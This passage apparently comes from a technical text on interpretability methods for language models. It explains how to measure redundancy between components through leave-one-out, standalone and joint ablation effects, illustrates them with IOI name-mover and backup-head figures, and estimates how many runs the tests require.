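| Finding a circuit | all the routes | noising and denoising together, or all minimal sufficient sets | noising alone, or one faithful circuit |
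| Disabling a behaviour | what blocks every route, and its side effects | joint ablation, with tests on other tasks | leave-one-out effects, or Shapley values read as damage |
| Dividing a total effect | shares that add up | Shapley or Owen values | leave-one-out or standalone effects |
| Describing the algorithm | how components combine and which are active | interactions, activity in the intact run, freezing and path patching | any single score per component |

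Many of these questions need the same few measurements, so it makes sense to report them whenever two components might be redundant. The pair can be two single components or two groups of them. The experimenter runs the model intact, with each member ablated in turn, and with both ablated, leaving everything outside the pair running normally. Gong and colleagues' IOI measurements give this report, in logits:

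| Measurement | How to get it | Name-movers | Backups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out effect | intact score minus score without this member | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Standalone effect | score with only this member minus score with neither | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| Joint effect | intact score minus score with neither | 1.30 for the pair | 1.30 for the pair |
| Activity in the intact run | direct contribution to the answer | 2.52 | 0.57 |

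The first three rows show how far the groups can replace each other, and the last row shows which group does most of the direct writing. In the three-component example, the same report for B1 and B2 would give each a leave-one-out effect of 0 and a standalone effect of 1, because A stays intact throughout.

With zero ablation, the report takes four runs per prompt, and the experimenter can record the activity during the intact run. Using replacement values from a corrupted prompt requires a fifth run to collect them. By comparison, Bayat Makou and colleagues count three runs for an ordinary patching test of one component. Two more runs, each ablating one member while freezing the other at its intact output, would show whether either member is in reserve. A full report on 100 prompts would therefore take at most 700 runs.

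If the joint effect is also close to zero, the pair may be irrelevant, or a third component may be able to replace both. To find out which, the experimenter has to add candidate components to the set, and each one doubles the number of combinations to run.
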